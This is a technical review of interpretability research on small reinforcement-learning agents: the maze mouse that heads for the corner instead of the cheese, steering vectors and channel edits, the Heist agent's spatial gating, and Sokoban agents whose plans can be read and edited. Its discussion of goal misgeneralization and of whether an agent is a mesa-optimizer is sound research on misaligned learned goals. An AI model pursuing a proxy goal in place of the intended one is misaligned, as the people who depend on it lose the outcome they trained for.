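| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
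| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The most useful feature is how close the cheese is to the corner. In a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) show a maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

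The team was most interested in the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. If the agent's sole goal were to reach its reward soon, only the number of steps would matter, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Turner had predicted from shard theory that straight-line distance would matter too, since cheese that looks close resembles the situations in which reward strengthened cheese-seeking. The regression supports his prediction even after controlling for the number of steps.

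This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.89), and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a second set of 10,000 runs, including it did not help in some regressions. When Mini and colleagues fitted the regression to 13 of the 15 networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in a fourth. They were more cautious about this feature than about the number of steps.

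The results show that the choice between cheese and corner depends on context, but not that the mouse has exactly two goals. Turner and colleagues had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed deviations as exceptions. They later called this a mistake, because the mouse sometimes settles in a dead end well below the corner. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports something similar in mazes with no walls and no cheese, where the mouse headed for the top right when it was near an edge or another corner but showed no clear preference in the middle. So "two goals" is a useful approximation, but the commenters who expected something stranger were partly right.

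Training left the 5×5 network with a strong pull towards the corner, even though "go to the corner" earns less reward than "go to the cheese", because a mouse that reaches the area still has to find the cheese. Turner took this as evidence against the view that training selects whichever goal earns the most reward and that the network's other learning tendencies only break ties. One reader doubted that anyone held that view, since it would also predict that networks memorise their training data.

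### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each is a grid of 16 by 16 activations, for a total of 32,768. Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less likely to seek cheese and had no other obvious effect. The team then found by eye ten more channels whose activations moved with the cheese.

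To test what these channels do, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with activations from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place shouldn't change the mouse's behavior, even if the walls differ. Activations from a maze with cheese somewhere else should make the mouse act as if its own cheese had moved there.

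Across 200 mazes, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. We shouldn't expect moving the cheese to change the action every time, because a mouse that is already ignoring the cheese may ignore it in the new place too. But if the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 11% should be zero, so they probably carry a little else as well.

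Another measure gave a less clear result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels were sensitive to the cheese's location. But the difference was small, and resampling the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect than resampling the random channels even when the cheese was in the same place. Turner found this result weaker than the hypothesis implied. One possible reason is that the team picked channels that have a large influence in general. Large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice are also lost in the average.

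### Sending the mouse somewhere else

The team then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the grid that corresponds to a chosen square, and let the rest of the network run normally. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. The edit failed in other mazes or for other squares.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to a target. They multiplied the probabilities of the correct action at each of the t steps, then took the t-th root so that long and short paths were comparable:

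$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These are roughly probabilities per step, so small differences compound over a path. If every step had the same probability, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time at 0.647 and 2.6% of the time at 0.695.

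Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of registering the cheese that the team hadn't found. Strengthening the edit in one channel didn't make up for leaving the others unedited, which also suggests that the information is spread across several places.

The further a target square was from the route to the top-right corner, the less likely the mouse was to go there, although the edit raised its chances at every distance. Turner roughly estimated that editing about eleven activations would succeed half of the time for targets towards the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Both estimates are below the forecasting question's threshold of success in 75% of mazes.

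This partly resembles Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search. The edit gives the mouse a new destination, and the mouse finds its way there using abilities it already had. However, none of these experiments shows that the network navigates by searching, and the edits only moved the mouse's target to a different place rather than giving it a new kind of goal.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

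The team also steered the mouse with differences between activations. Let h be the activations of the same middle layer with the mouse on its starting square. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{same maze without cheese})$$

For the top-right vector, they changed the maze instead. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when a path leads all the way to the extreme corner of the grid, so the team opened up such a path:

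$$v_{\text{top-right}} = h(\text{maze with a path to the extreme corner}) - h(\text{original maze})$$

(The main text of the paper has these terms the other way round. The order here follows its appendix and Turner's own account.)

To steer the mouse, they added a multiple α of either vector to the layer's activations at every step:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector trivially gives the activations for a maze without cheese. Everywhere else the mouse's position has changed, so the activations have too, and the subtraction might have done nothing useful. In fact it worked well across 100 mazes, but only in one direction:

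| Edit | Effect at decision squares |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector (α = −1) | Mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector (α = +1) | Little or no change |
| Add the top-right vector (α = +1) | Mouse more likely to turn towards the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector (α = −1) | Little or no change |

Grietzer suggested an explanation for the first two rows. Subtracting the vector may signal to the later layers that there is no cheese at that spot, while adding it signals that there is definitely cheese there, which those layers already detect. Turner had no explanation for the other two rows.

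All four results could occur if later layers treat signals below 0 as 0 and signals above 1 as 1. Visible cheese would set the cheese signal to 1, so subtracting 1 would turn it off, but adding 1 would have no effect. The original maze would set the corner signal to 0, so adding 1 would turn it on, but subtracting 1 would have no effect. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by measuring how later layers respond as α changes.

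Several checks suggest that the vectors have specific effects. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent instead of making it ignore cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. The cheese vector also worked in the other networks that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result for the 2×2 network was ambiguous. In one maze, the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly when Turner added the top-right vector at ten times its normal strength, but its choices stopped making sense at twenty times.

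The vectors also seem tied to places in the picture. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. When Turner took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. Small mazes sit in the centre of the picture, surrounded by walls, so their top-right corner is near the middle. The vector may therefore mean something like "go to this spot" instead of "go to the top-right corner".

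### Belief or motive

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why the channel wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the agent's representation of the maze regardless of the agent's goals.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. Channel 55 is an input to that computation, so editing the channel changes part of the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must consist of parts that don't look like motivation on their own. Grietzer's more specific reason was that several channels track the cheese but seem to encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as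 editing channel 55, whereas channel 42 affects only certain parts of the maze.

The reader accepted that motives are made of simpler parts, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. Someone who edits a belief has to predict how the agent will act on it, which gets harder as the agent's plans get more complicated. Editing a value would be more reliable, because it would change the goal of all those plans. Turner agreed, and said the project was more about how training shapes motives than about controlling powerful agents.

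In this report's terms, the question is whether the eleven channels belong to the world model or to a value circuit. Most of the evidence favours the world model:

- The channels mainly carry a location, as the resampling tests show.
- Subtracting the cheese vector often has exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, though not in every maze.
- When the team used resampling to "move" the cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored it, as it often ignores real cheese there. Whatever makes the mouse care about some cheese and not other cheese must therefore act on the channels' information, and probably lies mostly outside the channels.

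Grietzer's point about conditions is the best counterargument. If channels 42 and 55 encode the same location but lead to pursuit in different circumstances, they are more than a shared map. But they could also behave this way if both were beliefs and a different value circuit used each one.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* adds to the case for a separation by showing that the network registers distant cheese without acting on it. The paper trained probes to detect whether there was cheese anywhere in an otherwise empty maze. Regardless of how far away the mouse was, the probes were perfect in most layers and still 90% accurate at the policy's output. But the cheese affected the mouse's behaviour only when it was nearby. The cheese's effect on the later layers also shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. This effect was largest in the fully connected layer just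 before the outputs.

That makes the later layers a good place to look for a value circuit, but the study didn't edit them. The fully connected layer also feeds the network's critic, whose estimates should rise when the mouse is next to the cheese, so some of that layer's activity may be unrelated to choosing actions.

As in the corridor, the question is hard to settle while the agent only ever uses the cheese's location to go there. Researchers could separate belief from motive by training a mouse that uses the location in two ways. Suppose cheese earns a reward when the maze has a green border and a penalty when it has a red one. Two possible edits would then produce different behaviour:

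| Edit | Green border | Red border |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: "the cheese is on square X" | Goes to X | Avoids X |
| Motive: "go to square X" | Goes to X | Goes to X |

Another test could be run on the existing network. An edit to a motive should change how willing the mouse is to detour for cheese, wherever the cheese is, without changing the output of probes for the cheese's location. The cheese vector fails this test because it works only when the cheese is near one location.

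### Where the cheese and the corner compete

A follow-up in July 2023 looked for the point where the two goals conflict. It compared pairs of mazes that differed by a single wall, placed so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one maze and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, several channels responded to the direction of the path to the cheese. Channel 121 was highly active when the path led up, and channel 73 when it led right.

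These channels are reliable only in mazes like those used in training. The follow-up examined mazes with the mouse on a decision square and channel 73 highly active:

| Outcome | Cheese in the training area | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes right, towards the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| Mouse goes right, towards the corner | 0% | 65% |
| Mouse doesn't go right | 2% | 2% |

The mouse moves in the signaled direction equally often in both cases, but that direction leads to different places. Decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner in the first group, which may exaggerate the contrast. By this stage, the network no longer seems to represent the two goals separately. The same channel can signal a move right toward the cheese in one maze and toward the corner in another.

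To check that the signal affects behaviour, the follow-up put the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely helpful, and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of 1,000 mazes, up from 40%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but not that it is the source of the misgeneralized goal, since removing any upward push should help in these mazes. When the follow-up zeroed 16 important channels together, the mouse in the example maze still went to the cheese, so other channels must carry similar information.

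Together with the earlier results, this narrows the search for the value circuits. The middle of the network represents the cheese's location, and channels in the last convolutional layer carry signals for particular directions. Somewhere between them, the network combines information about the cheese, the corner and the walls into a direction. That step determines which goal the agent pursues, but the follow-up doesn't explain why these channels sometimes point towards the corner.

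### An agent that chooses between four targets

The mouse looks for only one kind of object, but a more recent study examined an agent that looks for four. In the game Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers used a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, and wanted to know whether it would have separate channels for each target.

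In the third and fourth convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, and a channel's average activity depended on which object was present. When the researchers swapped the objects during otherwise identical runs, the activity rose and fell in almost the same pattern each time, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers. Sparse autoencoders trained on these layers didn't find separate features for the objects, which makes it less likely that the network has dedicated features that are merely mixed together in the same channels.

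The researchers then put the four objects in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze with no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in the fourth layer changed its choice:

| Number added | Most common first target |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key (93%) |
| +4.8 | Green key (94%) |
| −5.8 | Red key (52%) |

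The agent still navigated competently. Getting it to go to the gem first was harder. Edits to the fourth layer did this at most 3% of the time, compared with 50% for edits to the first layer.

The researchers explain this with what they call spatial gating. Areas of the maze that the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it rise to near zero. In one example, a channel's average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Raising every activation therefore makes an early stage of the game look like a later one, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This account doesn't obviously explain why lowering the activations leads to the red key.

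A second experiment tested the idea more directly by setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, even though the maze was unchanged and the other arms were still open. It avoided the zeroed arms no matter which objects the researchers moved into them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to steer the agent reliably.

This second result is stronger evidence because zero is within the normal range of these activations, whereas adding a constant to a whole layer may push activations outside that range. Most of the results come from one stage of one network's training.

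Spatial gating has the same ambiguity as channel 55, though it may look more like a motive because it marks places to go rather than particular objects. A key disappears from the maze when the agent collects it, so a rise in activation could mean "no need to go there" or "nothing is there". Leaving a collected key visible but worthless would help to distinguish the two.

A researcher looking for value circuits who expected one channel per goal would have found something close to that in the mouse's cheese network, but would have missed how the Heist agent works. The networks differ in size as well as in task, so we can't tell whether the additional targets made the Heist agent work differently.

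### How training history shapes preferences

The experiments so far involve a few networks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained over a hundred agents in similar mazes and compared their behaviour without looking inside them. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most were then trained again with a different object. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

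Training had never asked the agents to choose between two rewarding objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the chance of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

Under this model, an agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds also prefers crosses to diamonds. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of pairs that hadn't been used to calculate them, so the agents' preferences were largely consistent.

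Those preferences also depended on the agents' training history. Agents still valued features of their first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature less. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

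Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines usually favoured colour. So a preference for shape or colour in one set-up may not carry over to another.

Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history alone. Their model has a few variables, such as how much the agent values crosses. It simulates how those variables would change if each stage of training pushed them towards higher reward. The predictions were accurate, including for kinds of training history that Brown and Young hadn't used to fit the model.

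This is some of the best support so far for shard theory's claim that past rewards help to predict an agent's goals. The results are less informative about context, because Brown and Young averaged each pair's results over many mazes, so an agent that always preferred the nearer object could look the same as one that was indifferent between them. Their variables also describe behaviour, and needn't correspond to anything inside the network. Checking whether they do would require examining the agents' networks, as Mini and colleagues did with the mouse agent.

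## Reading and changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

The maze experiments showed that researchers could send an agent somewhere new, but not how the agent worked out its route. It might have compared possible paths or followed cues from one square to the next. A network that plays Sokoban provides much better evidence of planning, because researchers can read a route from its activations before the agent takes it, and can change the route by editing those activations.

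### Why Sokoban demands foresight

A Sokoban player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, but can't pull a box or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the end.

A Sokoban level might have a corridor one square wide, with a box and a target at its far end. The entrance square is also a target, and a second box sits beside it. Pushing that box onto the entrance earns a point immediately but seals the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box. The player has to push the second box out of the way instead. An agent that always goes for the nearest reward will fail this level.

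### A network that runs three times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure like MuZero's. They called the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory, part of which it keeps and part of which it rewrites each time it runs. The version that researchers have studied most has three of these layers, and runs all three of them three times per move. If i is the encoded board at step t and s is the state of the three layers, then

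$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1} \qquad s_{t,n} = f(i_t,\, s_{t,n-1}) \quad \text{for } n = 1, 2, 3$$

Each run is called a tick. The policy and the critic's value estimate both use the output of the third tick. The state then carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a calculation it has already begun.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels that were not in its training data. A network with a built-in way to simulate the future solved 84%, and one whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 56%. But a ResNet, an ordinary image-processing network with no memory, solved 96%, so success on new levels is weak evidence of planning.

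Extra thinking time gave a stronger hint. When Guez and colleagues added "thinking steps" at the start of a level, during which the agent stayed still while its network kept running, it solved considerably more levels. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released their own copy of the DRC. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, mostly by preventing early mistakes. In levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them.

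### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can do the most damage. Training probably rewarded circling because it gives the network more ticks of computation before the agent pushes a box.

Several experiments support this. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions of the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps spent circling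 and waiting stayed roughly constant.

The network may not represent that it is pacing, since a probe trained to detect pacing did only modestly better than always answering "yes". None of this behaviour proves that the network plans, because extra ticks could help even a network that used them only to analyse the current board more thoroughly.

### Two facts about every square

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself, using their three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them and act on them. They guessed that a planner in this network would work square by square, since what happens on a Sokoban square depends mainly on its neighbours. They therefore looked for two concepts:

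- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, which way.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a board only after the episode ended.

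The main probes were linear "1×1" probes, which had 160 weights and received only the 32 activations that one layer stores for a single square. The researchers also trained probes on 3×3 patches of squares, and gave each kind a matching baseline that read the board instead of the activations.

They scored each probe with the macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the five values, F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of the true cases that it finds. The macro F1 is the plain average of the five. The agent never revisits most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.2. These are the averages across the five values:

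| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the agent's memory | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| 3×3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3×3 squares of the agent's memory | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The ranges cover the three layers. Reading a square's neighbours as well adds little, so most of the information about a square's future is stored at that square. The baseline is easy to beat because one square of the board contains almost no information about a route, but beating it does show that the network has moved information to that square from elsewhere on the board.

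Bush and colleagues also tested a rival hypothesis, that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". They trained linear probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than their baseline. If the network stores such a list, a linear probe can't read it.

The square-by-square plan extends far ahead. In Taufeeque and colleagues' copy of the agent, a similar probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

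### Plans that improve with time

The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. To see how these routes develop, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks per episode. They decoded the plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent eventually did. The match improved over the 15 ticks for both concepts.

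This also helps to explain the pacing. The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan's F1 was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. The F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and 0.60 outside them.

Any calculation that takes several ticks to settle would produce a rising score, whether or not it was a search. The blocked corridor allows a more specific test, because a network that extends its plan backwards from the far end should need more time when the corridor is longer. Bush and colleagues found that the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, respectively.

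### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers edited them. At a given square, they added the probe's weights w for the desired value k to the memory g:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 designs in eight orientations. In one set the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in the other it can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route in both. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

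| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across five sets for the agent's path in layer 3. The evidence is therefore strongest for boxes in layer 3 and weakest for boxes in layer 1. Plans decoded after the edits showed the long route, at least in the published examples, which suggests that the edits changed the agent's behaviour by changing its plan.

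These edits change the means the agent uses, whereas the edits in the corridor with the cheese and the crumb changed either an agent's beliefs or its goal. They don't make the Sokoban agent misjudge where the boxes are, and it still puts every box on a target. Retargeting it would require finding whatever makes the network connect boxes to targets.

### A stricter test

Levels with two obvious routes are easy to steer in. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on standard hard levels, where a wrong push can ruin everything. They also used a more precise edit. For a probe direction p and activations h, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's output to a chosen level α:

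$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

They also set the outputs for the other directions to zero. They then checked whether the next move followed the edit.

| Probe | Edits that worked | Positions where at least one of three directions worked |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the second measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would work at least once 87% of the time, so the higher figure doesn't show that stuck boxes explain the failures.

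The agent-direction result differs greatly from Bush and colleagues' 90.1–98.8%. Part of the gap arises because Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeated the edits at every step and looked at the whole route. The rest may reflect how the agent plans. In a simple level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could also use the agent probe to choose which one the agent took. When more paths were available, the agent probe had less influence and the box probe worked better. Bush and colleagues also noticed that decoded box routes contained fewer mistakes than the agent's own path. Both teams concluded that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and fits the agent's steps around that.

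The edits also wear off. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

### How the plans emerge in training

If the network uses these representations to plan, its benefit from extra thinking time should grow as they develop. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. Probe performance was strongly correlated with the number of additional levels solved, and the agent reliably benefited from extra time only once the plan representations were fairly well developed.

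This fits the planning account, but many abilities improve early in training, so any two of them would be correlated. The interventions are better evidence that the representations affect the agent's behavior.

### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The best supported of the three conditions for planning is that the agent's plans influence its actions, because the interventions show that the decoded plans affect what it does. The evidence that the agent forms plans is also systematic, since the probe scores cover thousands of episodes. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker and comes largely from examples the researchers selected, often in levels they had designed for the purpose.

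In one example, the network first plans to push a box through a corridor, which would stop the agent from getting behind the box, and then switches to a longer route. In others, it plans to push two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. The plan changed in all five published examples in which a new wall blocked a route, but in only three of five in which the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut. The network doesn't always resolve conflicts between boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

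An experiment in the appendices comes closer to a causal test. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels like the blocked corridor, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. They then edited the agent's memory to represent a future step into the corridor. When they made this edit in layer 2, the agent often pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved the level, although they hadn't edited the plan for that box. The edited part of the plan had changed another part that conflicted with it. This is a kind of evaluation, but a simple rule such as "don't leave a box where you will need to walk" could produce it.

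Taufeeque and colleagues use a stricter definition of search, in which a network must generate several plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. They found no sign of this, though they have low confidence in that conclusion. A probe could read the critic's value estimate from a whole layer almost perfectly, but probes on single squares didn't reveal separate values for competing plans. The whole-layer probe may just count the squares the agent will step on, because each step lowers the reward. In that case, the agent would compute the value from the plan instead of using it to choose the plan. Whether this agent is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense therefore depends on whether it chooses between plans by their value, which is the condition with the weakest evidence.

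It is also unclear how much of a world model the agent has. Bush's summary of the work, *Model-Free Planning*, argues that the agent's memory contains an implicit one, but accepts that this model doesn't approximate the full dynamics of the game. The box concept predicts how the agent's actions will change the board, but not what would happen if the agent acted differently, which a transition model would also cover. Any general knowledge of that kind is more likely to be in the weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined the weights of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues released.

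### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues found similar representations in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, and in one with nine layers and a single tick, so the plans don't depend on running the layers three times per move. In the nine-layer network, probes read box plans slightly better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but edits to layer 6 steered the boxes much more successfully.

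A ResNet with 24 blocks also represented both concepts. It has no memory, so it must build a new plan for every move as information passes through its layers. The probes for box routes improved until about layer 10, and the probes for the agent's path improved until about layer 16, as we would expect if the network planned the box movements first. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar plan in their own ResNet and confirmed that the plan didn't improve over successive steps.

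Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced the final part of their DRC, which accepts only boards of one size, with probes for the next move. Without further training of the layers that hold the plan, the modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training boards in both dimensions. This is a low success rate, but the agent had trained on boards of only one size. The result shows that much of the planning ability is in the recurrent layers.

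Bush and colleagues had less success with Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the agent approach direction concept that had worked in Sokoban. Probes did better at identifying the squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but the researchers reported no interventions to test whether the agent used this information. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost and changed as the game went on. In Sokoban the plan usually ran to the end of the level, so the concepts used there may not suit a game where the agent has to keep revising its plan.

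## The Sokoban agent's planning algorithm in its weights

Probing experiments showed that a Sokoban agent stores a plan and acts on it, but not how the network computes the plan. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied the weights of an agent that Taufeeque's team had released earlier. They report a transition model, a search process and something resembling a value function, all in a network trained model-free. The network is small enough to study this closely, with 1.28 million parameters, about 1% as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, according to their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

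### Path channels

The network's three layers have 32 channels each, and the researchers inspected all 96 while the agent played. In many of them, a strong activation on a square means that a box will later leave that square in a particular direction. A "down" channel, for example, is active on every square from which the agent will push a box down. Together, the "down" and "right" channels trace a route across the board. The researchers count 59 of these "path channels": 20 for the moves of boxes, 10 for the moves of the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. Among the other 37 channels, 8 mark targets, boxes or the agent, 8 encode the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

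Some channels mark a planned move with a strongly negative activation instead of a positive one, and most are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The researchers found the shifts by trying each possible one and keeping the best fit. Below, a "strong" activation is one that marks a planned move, whatever its sign.

The network uses two kinds of path channel to track roughly when each move will happen, as well as its direction. Short-term channels predict roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down, the short-term channel holds "right" and the long-term channel holds "down" until the first box has passed.

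The handover depends on how the network computes its activations. In simplified form, each activation h is

$$h \approx o \times \tanh(\mu + i \times j)$$

Here i and o carry signals and lie between −1 and 1, j lies between 0 and 1 and works like a valve, and μ is a constant that stands in for an older memory. Replacing that memory with its average lowered the agent's performance by 21%, so the formula is only an approximation. Before the box moves right, the short-term "right" channel keeps the valve of the short-term "down" channel nearly closed. Afterwards, the valve opens and lets the stored "down" signal through.

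### How a route grows

The encoder, which processes the image of the board, starts the routes by activating path channels on the squares just ahead of each box and just before each target. For the "right" channel, these are the squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, because a box moving right reaches the target from the left.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. A kernel is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position, and these kernels connect path channels to one another. Linear kernels copy an activation to the next square in the same direction. Some extend routes forwards from boxes, and others extend them backwards from targets. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route going down can continue to the right. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route normally runs straight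 until something stops it.

The encoder and the channels that mark targets and other fixed features add negative values at walls, at targets and beside boxes. These values stop the kernels from extending routes past the target or into walls.

A kernel can move information by only one square at a time, but each layer keeps its own copy of the plan, so a route can grow several squares in one step of the game. On a 20-by-20 board, the routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four steps. This gradual growth helps explain why the agent needs more thinking time for longer corridors. It also shows that at least some of the extra time goes into building routes, which answers the earlier objection that the time might only help the network analyse the current board.

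### Pruning a dead end

In one large level, the route growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight instead of turning, because the linear kernels are stronger. Further on, it turned and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the route through the same kernels that had built it. This weakened the straight route at the junction, so the alternative turn became active, and the new route met the one coming from the box.

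To test this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones. The network then kept the blocked route, and its plan went through the wall.

They then ran a similar test on 512 levels. They picked moments when a planned move lost more than half its strength in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. If the negative square causes the loss, making it positive should prevent the loss. It did in 85% of cases for long-term channels but only 49% for short-term ones. The researchers think short-term activations also weaken for other reasons, such as competition between directions or a risk of getting a box stuck. That is plausible, but the test strongly supports this account of pruning only for the more distant parts of a plan.

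### One box, two equal routes

Suppose a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down. The network runs three times, or ticks, per step. By the second tick of the first step, the encoder has started both routes, and the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active on the box's square. The linear kernels extend each route, and the turn kernels continue it around the corner. Towards the end of the second step, the "down" channel dominates on the box's square and the "right" channel fades.

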